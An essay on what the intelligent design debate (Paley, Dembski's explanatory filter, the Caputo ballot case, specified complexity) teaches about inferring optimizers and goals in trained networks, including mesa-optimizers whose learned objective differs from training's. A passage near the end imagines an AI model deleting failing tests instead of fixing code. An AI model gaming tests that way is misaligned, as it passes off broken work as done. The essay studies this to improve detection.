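# What the debate over inferring design teaches about detecting optimization in trained models

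## What it means to infer an optimizer

A design inference is reasoning from the features of an object or event to an intelligent cause. The best-known example is in *Natural Theology* (1802), in which the English clergyman William Paley argued for the existence of God from the workings of living things. Paley wrote that someone who kicked a stone while crossing a heath might suppose that, for all he knew, it had lain there forever, but that a watch found on the same ground would need a different explanation. In the watch, a coiled spring turns a box, a chain carries the motion to a train of wheels, and the wheels move a pointer at a steady rate. If the parts had a different size, shape or order, the watch would not tell the time. Because the parts suited this purpose so closely, Paley inferred a maker who had understood the watch's construction and intended its use. He then applied the same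 reasoning to the eye, which he compared with a telescope.

AI researchers are tempted to make a similar inference when a trained neural network does something well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters, trained to estimate how good a chess move is. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting only solutions in which every move was right. Memory cannot explain the puzzle result, since only 1.33 percent of the positions had appeared in the training data. Conventional engines are strong because they work through possible continuations, but nobody programmed this network to do that. Someone who watches it find a long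 combination may still suspect that something inside it is searching for a way to win.

In both cases, an object does something that very few arrangements of its parts would do, the outcome is one that somebody could want, and the observer infers optimization. But the two observers locate the optimization differently. Paley inferred a maker outside the watch, at some earlier time, and did not think the watch itself searched for ways to tell the time. The observer of the chess network suspects that an optimization process is running inside the network now.

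Inferring an optimizer involves three separate questions. Did some process optimize this object? Is the object itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches among possibilities for ones that score well on a criterion? If so, what does it optimize for?

### Training and the dispute over design

We know that some process optimized a trained network, and its makers can name that process, which is gradient descent. A network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and the outputs are useless. Engineers choose a loss function, which measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones on a batch of examples. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction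 that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another batch. Ruoss and colleagues ran gradient descent for 10 million steps with 4,096 examples at a time. Their examples were legal moves in positions from 10 million human chess games. Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that uses search, labelled each move with its estimated chance of winning.

The design debate is entirely about this easy question. Paley could examine the eye but not how it was made, and he held that any such fitting of means to an end implies a mind. He denied that a watch that made other watches would weaken his case, writing that a stream may grind corn but nobody would conclude that the stream built the mill. Charles Darwin later described how such fitting can arise without a mind. Variations arise without any plan, natural selection keeps the ones that help their bearers survive and reproduce, and over many generations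 organisms come to fit their surroundings closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* explains that this undercuts the premise that unguided natural causes cannot produce design-like features.

Biologists and philosophers of science reject intelligent design, the modern movement that revived the inference to a designer, as an account of life. The arguments over why it fails are still useful because its critics have had to work out what an observer must know before concluding that a mind designed an object. People who infer inner goals from a network's performance need much of the same knowledge.

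### Optimizers and goal-directed systems

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer in AI safety research. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. The definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer.

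Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. The model it produces might sometimes meet the definition too, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing among them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix proposed as the opposite of "meta", and call the training process that produced it the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a model, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the model's own search uses to select its outputs. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective yielded good performance during training, and it may differ from the base objective.

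A bottle cap is an example of something that has been optimized but is not itself an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, by considering possible shapes for something that would hold water in. The example comes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, who credits it to a conversation with Abram Demski. Filan used it against definitions based only on outcomes. Under these definitions, a system optimizes some quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle.

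Filan conceded that the cap is not a decisive counterexample, because one can require "optimizer" to be a simpler description of the system than "rigid object of a certain shape". His stronger counterexample is his own liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. An outcome test would therefore absurdly class his liver as an optimizer of his bank balance.

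Defining optimizers by their inner workings avoids these absurdities, but it is hard to do precisely. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people determine whether a system is an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism.

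The chess program is hard to classify. Its network scores one move at a time, and ordinary code around it runs through the legal moves, roughly 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score. Together, the network and code search over possible outputs, though only one move deep, so the whole program arguably meets the definition of an optimizer, and one that people built on purpose. To call the network itself a mesa-optimizer, we would have to find a search within its calculation of a single score. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of look-ahead inside a network of similar design and strength from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, and suggested that DeepMind's network may have learned something like it.

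Goal-directedness is a different property, and one can assess it without examining a system's internals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They define a system as goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimizing that objective. For example, a mouse in a simple grid can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Whatever happens inside the mouse's head, its goal-directedness towards cheese is at its maximum if it always heads for the cheese and zero if it moves at random.

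A system can be goal-directed without being an optimizer, or an optimizer without being goal-directed. A game-playing network that relied on reflexes and did no search would be highly goal-directed towards winning if its reflexes were good enough. A program that searches thousands of positions with a hopeless scoring rule is an optimizer, but assuming that it is trying to win would be a poor way to predict its moves. Goal-directedness also depends on how the observer describes the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a mouse might be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and that telling these apart is very hard in general. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that each one measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This does not seem a strong enough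 reason to give up measuring, since we still learn something from a model that predicts well, but it is a fair warning against inferring a single goal from a good fit.

The same difficulty arises in identifying what an optimizer optimizes for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. An agent trying to reach a door and an agent trying to reach something red would behave identically in those mazes, so watching the agent there cannot show which objective it has learned. To find out, someone has to test it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

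The chess network's training labels show how much the behavior rewarded in training can differ from winning. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100 percent chance of winning, whether mate was three moves away or five. Training optimized the network to match estimates of the chance of winning, and those estimates did not favor faster wins. In crushing positions, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and could end up drawing or even losing. This behavior leaves open whether the network has any objective of its own.

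### Likelihoods and base rates

Probability theory gives a general rule for how much a striking performance should raise our confidence that an optimizer is at work. A simple example with dice is enough to show the rule.

Suppose a box holds 99 fair dice and one loaded die, which lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces one time in ten. Someone draws a die at random, rolls it four times and gets four sixes. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood is (1/6)⁴, or 1/1,296, for the fair die and (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, for the loaded die. The evidence is therefore 81 times as probable if the die is loaded.

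That figure does not yet give the probability that the die is loaded. For that one also needs the base rate, which is how common loaded dice were in the box before anyone rolled. Bayes' theorem in odds form combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the likelihoods

The odds on "loaded" start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 81 gives 81 to 99, a probability of 45 percent. The die is still slightly more likely to be fair than loaded, even though a fair die would produce this run of sixes only about once in 1,300 attempts. If ten of the hundred dice had been loaded, the same rolls would give a probability of 90 percent. If the box had held a thousand dice, only one of them loaded, the probability would be 7.5 percent.

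The 1/1,296 is the probability of the rolls if the die is fair, though it is commonly mistaken for the probability that the die is fair. The sequence three, one, six, two also has a probability of 1/1,296 on the fair die, but its probability on the loaded die is 1/2,000, so it mildly favours fairness. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without itself being improbable, and that such evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to another. This bears directly on the explanatory filter, the intelligent design advocate William Dembski's procedure for inferring design by ruling out the alternatives.

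The die was easy because the example specified how it was loaded, but we have no such specification for a designer whose aims are unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober argues that the probability of a designer making vertebrate eyes as we find them could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what one assumes about the designer. The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen replies that "chance" is just as vague, and that if its defenders may fill in the details, so may defenders of design. Both are right that a hypothesis this vague gives no definite probability. Likewise, "this network is an optimizer" gives no probability to any particular chess move until somebody adds what the network is optimizing for and how well it searches.

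A comparison also covers only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Paley considered whether the watch was one of the many possible combinations of matter, or the work of a "principle of order", and design looked better than either. He did not consider natural selection, and nobody in 1802 could have worked out its likelihood.

For trained networks, the rival explanations are at least known. A network may search internally, or it may rely on many heuristics, rules of thumb tuned by training. Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, explained in an interview on AXRP, the AI safety research podcast that Filan hosts, that the two kinds of network can behave identically throughout training. Their behaviour in training then can't distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio in the theorem is 1. If one in ten game-playing networks of some kind searched internally, and both kinds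 played equally well, the odds that a given network searched would still be 1 to 9 after it had won a thousand games. The one in ten is hypothetical, since nobody has counted how many trained networks search internally. Good play would be evidence of inner search only if heuristics were less likely to produce it, and researchers dispute whether training favours inner search for such reasons.

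## The rigged ballots and the explanatory filter

The standard example in the modern design debate is Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat who was clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, from 1961 to 1991. Before each election, his office drew lots to decide which party would come first on the ballot. Politicians wanted the top line because they believed it won votes. By August 1984 the Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws, and local Republicans sued.

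*Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, gives the plaintiffs' account of the draw. Caputo stood behind a counter and a glass partition, folded two slips of paper into tiny plastic capsules, shook them in a box and took them out one at a time. The witnesses said they couldn't see exactly how he filled the capsules because of the way he turned his body. One of them, David Wildstein, recalled in *Ballot Draw Day* (2026) that he suspected Caputo of freezing a capsule or denting it with a fingernail, but he still does not know how Caputo did it.

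If every draw was fair, 41 draws are like 41 tosses of a coin. They can come out in 2⁴¹ ways, or about 2.2 trillion, all equally probable. In 41 of these sequences the Republicans win exactly once, and in one they never win. The probability of a result at least as favourable to the Democrats as the real one is therefore

(41 + 1) / 2⁴¹ ≈ 0.000000000019

or about 2 in 100 billion. Caputo's side preferred to count only the draws he had made himself since 1968, which the Democrats had won 14 times out of 14. A fair coin does that once in 16,384 attempts, which is far less astonishing but still hard to put down to luck.

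The judges wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but they did not conclude that anybody had cheated. They let the result stand. The election was over and the trial court had found no evidence of fraud, so they only recommended safeguards, such as a draw in full view of the witnesses. Justice Robert Clifford, who wanted to make the safeguards compulsory, pointed out that Caputo had not made all 41 draws himself, and blamed the system rather than Caputo.

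### Dembski's filter

William Dembski's procedure leaves no room for that verdict. In *The Design Inference* (1998) he used the Caputo case to motivate the explanatory filter, which assigns every event to regularity, chance or design. The categories exclude one another, and Dembski stipulates that design is whatever the other two leave over. Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, a critical review of the book, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

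1. Ask whether the event was highly probable. If it was, attribute it to a regularity and stop.
2. If not, ask whether the event is sufficiently improbable on the chance hypothesis and also "specified". Unless it meets both conditions, attribute it to chance and stop.
3. If it meets both, conclude that it happened by design.

Improbability alone can't justify inferring design, because every particular sequence of 41 fair draws is equally improbable. Dembski therefore requires the event to fit a pattern that the observer could have supplied without looking at the event. He compares the pattern to an archer's target, which is no evidence of skill if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards. The observer can still identify the pattern after the event, just as codebreakers can find a cipher's key after intercepting a message and still be confident that the message had a meaning. But the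 background knowledge that suggests the pattern must not change the event's probability under the chance hypothesis. In Caputo's case the pattern is "at least 40 Democrats in 41 draws", and anyone who knew his party could have thought of it.

Dembski ties the required improbability to the number of opportunities for such an event. He keeps chance as an explanation if an event of this kind would more likely than not have happened at least once across all those opportunities. He sets a limit for any context by multiplying 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe by 10⁴⁵ changes of state per second and 10²⁵ seconds, which allows at most 10¹⁵⁰ specified events in all of history. Caputo's probability of 2 in 100 billion is far too high to rule out chance under that limit. In *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, a reply to the philosopher Robin Collins, Dembski argues that a court would allow for far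 fewer opportunities, since otherwise it would never convict anybody.

### What the filter leaves out

Fitelson and colleagues mainly object that the filter considers how probable the evidence is under chance, but never how probable it is under design. The second probability is easy to estimate in Caputo's case. Suppose he cheated in a way that put the Democrats first 95 percent of the time. The probability of exactly 40 Democratic wins in 41 draws is then 41 × 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.26. If the draws were fair, it is 41/2⁴¹. The evidence is about 14 billion times as probable if he cheated, which is why it is such strong evidence against a fair draw.

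Their lottery examples show what goes wrong without this comparison. Jones buys one of 10,000 tickets and wins. If this is the only lottery in history, the filter requires us to reject the hypothesis that it was fair, merely because Jones won. After about 7,000 such lotteries, the probability of at least one such win passes one half, and the filter requires us to keep that hypothesis, even if we have good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin rigged the draw. But the number of other lotteries hardly matters in either case. We should ask whether a serious alternative makes Jones's win more probable.

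Suppose someone fills an urn from one of two buckets, so that either 10 percent or 1 percent of its balls are green. We draw ten balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and seven are green. The probability of this is about 1 in 114,000 with the 10 percent mixture and 1 in 860 billion with the 1 percent mixture. By Dembski's reasoning we should reject both hypotheses, because under either one we would expect most of the drawn balls not to be green. But we know that one of them is true, and the evidence favours the 10 percent mixture by about 7.5 million to one.

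Dembski also wants to eliminate chance as a whole category. But "some chance process or other" gives the evidence no definite probability, so rejecting the category requires a complete list of the chance processes that could have produced the event. Dembski accepts this. He told Collins that the inference is not an argument from ignorance, partly because it presupposes that someone has identified every relevant chance hypothesis. But people rarely have such a list. Fitelson and colleagues point out that the requirement would have kept Paley from inferring a watchmaker, although he reasonably preferred that explanation to random physical processes without claiming to have surveyed every alternative.

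The filter also cannot handle mixed causes. On a fair coin each Democratic win has a probability of one half, so the filter attributes each individual draw to chance but the whole run to design. If honest deputies made some of the draws and Caputo rigged the rest, the right explanation combines chance and design, which the filter has no category for. In 2008 Dembski wrote that he had "pretty much dispensed with" the filter because it wrongly suggests that chance, necessity and design exclude one another (quoted by a Peaceful Science forum contributor in *Dembski and Swamidass*). He has since written, in *Retirement ≠ Repudiation*, that specified complexity, his name for the combination of improbability and specification, enables the filter to detect design, and that his position on this has not changed.

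### An honest but biased draw

Fitelson and colleagues also imagine that Caputo, with the most honest of intentions, spun a roulette wheel on which the double zero meant "Republican" and every other number meant "Democrat". An American wheel has 38 slots, so the probability of exactly 40 Democratic wins in 41 spins is

41 × (37/38)⁴⁰ × (1/38) ≈ 0.37

If the cheat succeeds 95 percent of the time, the same result has a probability of 0.26, so the evidence slightly favours the honest wheel, by a factor of 1.4. If he succeeded 37 times in 38, the result would be exactly as probable as with the wheel, and if he never let the Republicans win, its probability would be zero. The run of draws can rule out a fair coin, but it can't show whether Caputo meant to favour his party.

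Dembski dismissed the wheel because background knowledge makes it unlikely that Caputo innocently used a biased device. This is sensible, but, as Fitelson and colleagues note, it departs from his own procedure, under which he should assess the probability of the event, not of the regularity. He was in effect appealing to a base rate. If cheating clerks were a thousand times as common as honest clerks with absurd roulette wheels, the odds after the evidence would still be about 700 to 1 in favour of cheating.

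A more ordinary bias would be harder to dismiss. A clerk who always dropped the Democratic capsule in last and shook the box feebly might usually pull it out first without meaning to. One could test for this by having a Republican follow the same routine with the same equipment. If the Democrats still usually came first, the fault would lie in the routine rather than in a trick by the clerk. Something a little like this test happened after 1985, when Caputo began to let his deputy make the draws. According to Wildstein, the Democrats still came first, so either the routine was biased or the deputy knew the trick.

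### Dembski's defence of elimination

Dembski replied to the review in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, an article for the website Metanexus. He corrected Fitelson and colleagues, who had wrongly written that the judges found against Caputo. His main argument was that nobody can compare likelihoods without already having a specified pattern. The draws produced one particular sequence, which had a probability of 1 in 2.2 trillion if each draw was like a fair coin toss. The court's figure of 1 in 50 billion is the probability of getting that sequence or any other at least as favourable to the Democrats. Dembski says the likelihood approach cannot explain why this is the right group of sequences to use.

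The calculation does not support this. If a cheat succeeds 95 percent of the time, the exact sequence, with no grouping, has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.0064. Dividing this by 1/2⁴¹, the sequence's probability under chance, gives 14 billion again, because grouping multiplies both likelihoods by 41, the number of possible positions for the Republican win, and that factor cancels. Grouping is essential only when judging the chance hypothesis by a single small probability.

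Dembski made a better point in his reply to Collins, using the example of a radio signal from space that consists of prime numbers. Until someone notices the primes, nobody can see that an intelligent sender would make the signal more probable. People do often have to notice a pattern before they can think of the hypothesis that explains it, but a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data can be made to fit any result. The hypothesis "Caputo intended exactly this sequence" gives whatever sequence turned up a probability of 1, which is 2.2 trillion times its probability under a fair coin, even if the sequence looks like noise.

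Base rates deal with that danger. There are 2.2 trillion such hypotheses, one for each sequence. Without some reason to expect one plan more than another, each gets only a 2.2-trillionth of whatever probability we give to Caputo's having planned a sequence at all, and the advantage disappears. "He favoured his own party" doesn't have its probability divided in this way, because it was a plausible motive before anyone counted the draws. Dembski has moved towards this view. He conceded to Collins that his book had placed no limit on how many patterns an observer could generate, and said that the number of patterns must count towards the opportunities for a match.

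In the Metanexus article, Dembski also gave an urn example of his own. One urn holds five white and five black balls, and another holds seven white and three black. Someone draws 1,000 balls from one of the urns, putting each back before drawing the next, and all are white. The probability of drawing only white balls is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for the first urn and 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ for the second. Comparing these probabilities favours the second urn enormously, but Dembski says the only sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either.

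He is right, and the example shows that the best of several bad hypotheses may still be bad. But we draw his conclusion readily because we can think of a better hypothesis, such as someone picking out white balls on purpose. Even if only one experimenter in a billion would do that, it would explain the result far better than either urn. In Fitelson and colleagues' example, the observer knows there is no third possibility, so rejecting both hypotheses would mean rejecting the truth. A terrible fit is a good reason to look for another hypothesis, but it does not establish any particular one.

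### What a designer would do

If design has to be compared with other explanations by likelihood, its defenders need to work out what it predicts, which depends on what they assume about the designer. Sober adds that they need evidence for the designer's aims and abilities that is independent of the thing they want to explain. We have such evidence about Caputo, who was a Democrat, knew that the top line of the ballot was an advantage, and drew the names himself. But explaining the eye by a designer who wanted to make eyes is circular if the eye is the only evidence for that wish.

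Dembski thinks this demand is misconceived. He says that designers innovate, and that we could not predict what an inventor would do without becoming that inventor. He also quotes Sober's concession that archaeologists sometimes dig up tools of unknown function and still reasonably identify them as tools. But archaeologists know a good deal about the makers, including what people's hands can do and what marks their work leaves on stone. And if designers were so unpredictable that design made no outcome more probable than any other, no outcome could be evidence of design.

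The philosopher Lydia McGrew, in *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004), proposed a way around Sober's demand. She argued that even if we know nothing about a particular designer's motives, we can get a likelihood from how often familiar agents make things of various kinds. This seems right for stone tools, where the suspected makers are people. Sebastian Lutz, in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* (2025), objects that advocates of intelligent design leave the designer unspecified. Since the designer might be all-powerful and all-knowing, they have no grounds for assuming it would choose as humans do.

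Lutz also restates Sober's point in more general terms. A theory is testable only if, given well-supported background assumptions, it raises or lowers the probability of some possible observation. By Bayes' theorem, if the theory doesn't change the probability of an observation, making that observation doesn't change the probability of the theory. Lutz defines intelligent design as only the claim that some designer made certain complex things. This is as consistent with a designer who probably would not make an eye as with one who probably would. Lutz concludes that the claim doesn't change the probability of any observation, so no observation can support it or count against it.

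This last step is open to question. Being able to imagine every sort of designer doesn't make every sort equally probable, and someone willing to assign probabilities to them could calculate an average. But the result would depend on those probabilities, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify them. Lutz's new argument also differs from Sober's earlier case, which tested theories only against each other, because it needs no rival theory. *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design* (Lutz, 2011) argued that Sober's case relied on a contentious hidden premise.

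Lutz advises defenders of design to specify the designer, but warns them against basing the designer's aims on facts they already know. For example, they could make their theory testable by adding the statement that cats have holes in their fur where their eyes are, but all the predictions would then come from that statement and none from the claim about a designer.

### Hypotheses about a model's goals

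Researchers can make the same empty addition when they attribute a goal to a trained model. If they observe the model's behavior and then declare that behavior to be its goal, the goal gives them no predictions beyond what they have already recorded.

Ruling out random behaviour is not enough to show that a model is optimizing. Suppose that an AI model, asked to repair faulty programs, deletes the failing test instead of fixing the fault in 40 tasks out of 41. Nobody would think it was choosing at random. It may be deleting tests as a means to a passing result, or training may have left it with a habit of deleting whatever triggers an error message, in which case it is more like the honest roulette wheel. Either could easily produce the 40 deletions.

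A model that deletes tests may be pursuing a passing result, or it may only have a habit of deleting them. As with the maze of red doors, researchers can tell which only where the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. They could set tasks in which deleting a test counts as a failure, and say so in the instructions. If the model is pursuing a passing result, it should mostly stop deleting tests, and if it has only the habit, it should carry on. This prediction assumes that the model understands the new rule, because a model that was pursuing a passing result but misunderstood the rule would also carry on.

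## The bacterial flagellum and specified complexity

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning its flagella, thin filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. The flagellum looks so much like a machine that it has become the intelligent design movement's favourite biological example. Dembski has tried to show by calculation that it was designed, using specified complexity, which combines improbability with ease of description. His early books used the term loosely, sometimes for a quantity and sometimes for a property that an object either has or lacks. *Specification* (Dembski, 2005) gave it a definite formula.

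### Counting the targets on the wall

A run of 100 heads is no less probable than any other sequence of 100 fair coin tosses, at 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but it is much easier to describe. To capture this difference, Dembski first defines a quantity called specificity:

specificity = −log₂[φ(T) · P(T|H)]

Here T is the pattern, or target, that the event fits, and H is the chance hypothesis, or baseline. P(T|H) is the probability of hitting the target if H is true. φ(T) is the number of patterns that the observer can describe at least as simply as T. The negative logarithm converts the product into bits, so halving the product adds one bit.

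Only one other sequence, 100 tails, is as easy to describe as 100 heads, so φ is 2 and the specificity is 99 bits. A typical sequence has no description shorter than a list of its tosses, so nearly every other sequence is at least as easy to describe. φ is then close to 2¹⁰⁰, which cancels the improbability and leaves a specificity of about zero.

Dembski explains why φ is needed by returning to his archer, whose arrow has now hit a tiny target on a large wall. The shot is impressive if that is the only target. If a million equally small targets cover the wall, the archer's chance of hitting one by luck may be a million times greater, and a hit on any of them would have impressed us just as much. φ counts these targets and supplies the limit on patterns that his 1998 book lacked.

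Dembski's poker hands show how a longer description can offset a hand's rarity. Of the 2,598,960 possible hands, 4 are royal flushes and 3,744 are full houses. Each name is two words long, so Dembski treats φ, the number of patterns with descriptions at least as short, as roughly equal for both. A royal flush is 936 times rarer, which makes its specificity about 10 bits higher. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" fits only one hand, so it is four times rarer than a royal flush. But its specificity is much lower, because its longer description makes φ much larger.

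Dembski still allows for the number of opportunities as well, since a thousand archers with full quivers may be almost bound to hit something. In place of his earlier figure of 10¹⁵⁰, he uses 10¹²⁰, the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper limit on the number of bit operations that the observable universe could have performed in its history. Specified complexity is then

χ = −log₂[10¹²⁰ · φ(T) · P(T|H)]

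Dembski infers design if χ is greater than 1 for every chance hypothesis that might explain the event. The product is then below one half, the cut-off he had already used in the explanatory filter. This standard is demanding because the factor of 10¹²⁰ subtracts about 399 bits from χ. A run of 100 heads scores about −300, and a run would need 401 heads to pass.

### The missing probability

Dembski describes the flagellum as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". He supposes a dictionary of 100,000 basic concepts and counts four of them in this phrase. There are (10⁵)⁴, or 10²⁰, ways to choose four concepts in order, so he puts φ at about 10²⁰. The flagellum then passes the test if

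P(T|H) < ½ × 10⁻¹⁴⁰

The argument now depends on P(T|H). Dembski says H must take into account "Darwinian and other material mechanisms", so P(T|H) is the probability that evolution would produce the flagellum. He does not give a value. In 2005 he wrote that the precise calculation "has yet to be done", though he thought preliminary estimates pointed to design. His later article *Specified Complexity Made Simple* gives no figure for the flagellum either, and calls the probability of forming *E. coli*'s DNA, with or without natural selection, "far from clear".

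One of the estimates Dembski had in mind appears in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). Elsberry and Shallit (2011) criticized it in detail in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*. The estimate multiplies the probabilities that the necessary proteins arise, that they come together in one place, and that they fit together correctly. To calculate the second probability, Dembski takes the fraction of the cell's 4,289 kinds of protein that would work and raises it to the power of the number of protein molecules needed. This assumes that proteins are drawn at random from the cell and that every kind is equally common.

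Raising a fraction to such a high power makes the result sensitive to the guesses behind it. Dembski assumed that each protein had 10 adequate substitutes. With 11, the probability changes by about eleven orders of magnitude, and with 22 or more it rises above 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the limit he was then using. Under his method for the first step, any working protein of 1,153 or more amino acids would count as designed.

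Better guesses would not fix the estimate, because it assumes random assembly, and no reputable biologist thinks the flagellum arose that way. Elsberry and Shallit point out that if loose proteins happened to come together as a flagellum, the bacterium would not even pass it on to its descendants. The estimate therefore provides no information about P(T|H). Similarly, the probability that randomly chosen weights would play grandmaster-level chess is minute, but it is not the probability that training will produce a network that plays at that level.

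Dembski justified the random-assembly model by appealing to "irreducible complexity", the biochemist Michael Behe's term for a system that stops working if it loses any of its parts. If such a system could not have been useful until it was complete, gradual selection would seem unable to build it. Elsberry and Shallit counter with a 2006 article by Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*. Researchers keep finding that flagellar proteins have relatives in other organisms and that some bacteria make working flagella without proteins once thought essential, so the list of unique and indispensable parts has been shrinking. Proteins with relatives elsewhere need not have arisen from scratch for the flagellum, since evolution can modify a protein that already does another job.

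Pallen and Matzke also proposed a sequence of steps by which the flagellum could have evolved. Elsberry and Shallit admit that the proposed routes are less detailed than one might like, and a possible route could still be improbable. Neither this work nor Dembski provides a value for P(T|H), but only Dembski's argument needs one, and it must be extraordinarily small.

Dembski's description is also broader than his event. The four-concept phrase fits any propeller with a motor that turns both ways, whatever its parts, but Dembski says that T as an event is the pathway leading to the flagellar structure of *E. coli*. To use φ = 10²⁰, he would need the probability that evolution produces anything fitting the phrase, which is at least as high as the probability of the *E. coli* structure and could be much higher. He could instead use the probability of that particular structure, but then he would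 need a longer description and a larger φ.

### A baseline that moves

Elsberry and Shallit criticised Dembski's books of 1998 to 2004, but their main objection also applies to the 2005 formula. They found that he calculated probabilities in two incompatible ways. He sometimes calculated how probable the outcome was given the process that produced it, and at other times ignored the process and treated every possible outcome as equally probable.

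Dembski adapted a string of 1,000 ones and zeros from the film *Contact*, in which blocks of ones represent the prime numbers from 2 to 89. He calculated its probability as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, by assuming that ones and zeros are equally common. But 977 of the digits are ones, and a source that emitted ones at that rate would produce the string with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. If the source instead chose each of the 24 block lengths at random from the 25 primes below 100, the probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. The first figure is far below Dembski's threshold of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ and the other two are far above it, so whether his test finds design depends on the baseline.

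Dembski treated natural patterns just as inconsistently. He said that ice crystals are not evidence of design because the properties of water make their shape inevitable, which takes into account the process that forms them. But in discussing the Fibonacci numbers in the arrangement of leaves, he seems to have accepted the pattern as specified complexity and moved the design back to the plant. Elsberry and Shallit add that snow occasionally forms triangular crystals, which had no detailed explanation when they wrote. Dembski's procedure would have attributed these to design and ordinary six-sided snowflakes to necessity.

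The baseline should be the distribution that physics, chemistry and natural selection would produce without a designer. A uniform distribution is easy to calculate with, but it leaves out all three. Dembski's 2005 definition of H is right in principle, but calculating the probability under it requires knowing a good deal about how the object arose.

### What the observer already knows

Specified complexity also depends on the observer's background knowledge. Dembski's example is a string that begins 0100011011 and looks like the result of coin tosses, but lists the binary numbers in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on. φ drops from enormous to small once someone notices this. Dembski replies that only one observer needs to discover the pattern, and that what they discover is an objective fact about the string. This seems right for a string with such an obvious rule.

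A pattern's simplicity is harder to accept when it comes from the observer's vocabulary. Suppose we count concepts in a royal flush as Dembski does for the flagellum. If "royal flush" is two concepts, φ is 10¹⁰ and the specificity is about −14 bits. If a poker player's dictionary has a single entry for it, φ is 10⁵ and the specificity is about +3 bits. The cards and their probability are the same in both cases. A difference of 17 bits would not matter for an event that passed the test by hundreds of bits, but it could decide a close case.

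Elsberry and Shallit also doubted that Dembski's patterns are independent of the events they fit. An observer could describe Caputo's first 41 draws as "at most one Republican", then change "one" to "two" if the next draw favored a Republican. The observer could keep doing this to fit a pattern to any sequence. The 2005 formula largely answers this objection, because every exception lengthens the description and raises φ. They also noticed that the string of primes in *No Free Lunch* leaves out 59, so the pattern Dembski said he recognized does not fit the string he printed.

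### The "law of conservation of information"

Dembski claimed that evolution could not be the source of specified complexity. Under his "law of conservation of information", chance, natural law and combinations of the two cannot generate it. He reasoned that if a process turns inputs into outputs, the probability of getting an input that leads to a given target is exactly the probability of the target itself. An improbable target therefore requires an equally improbable set of inputs, so Dembski concluded that the process had only passed on specified complexity that was already present.

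This works only if one calculates the output's probability from the process that produced it. Elsberry and Shallit give a simple counterexample for the uniform baseline, which treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. Their procedure starts with an empty string and adds the result of each coin toss to both ends. After 500 tosses, the string is a 1,000-digit palindrome. Only 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length are palindromes, so the uniform baseline assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to a pattern that can be described in one word. This trivial procedure has therefore produced about 500 bits of specified complexity, and more tosses would produce more.

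If we calculate the probability given the process, however, a palindrome is certain and has no specified complexity. The law holds on this reading, but it means little more than that a process seldom produces what is improbable for that process. It cannot show that the flagellum is improbable for evolution.

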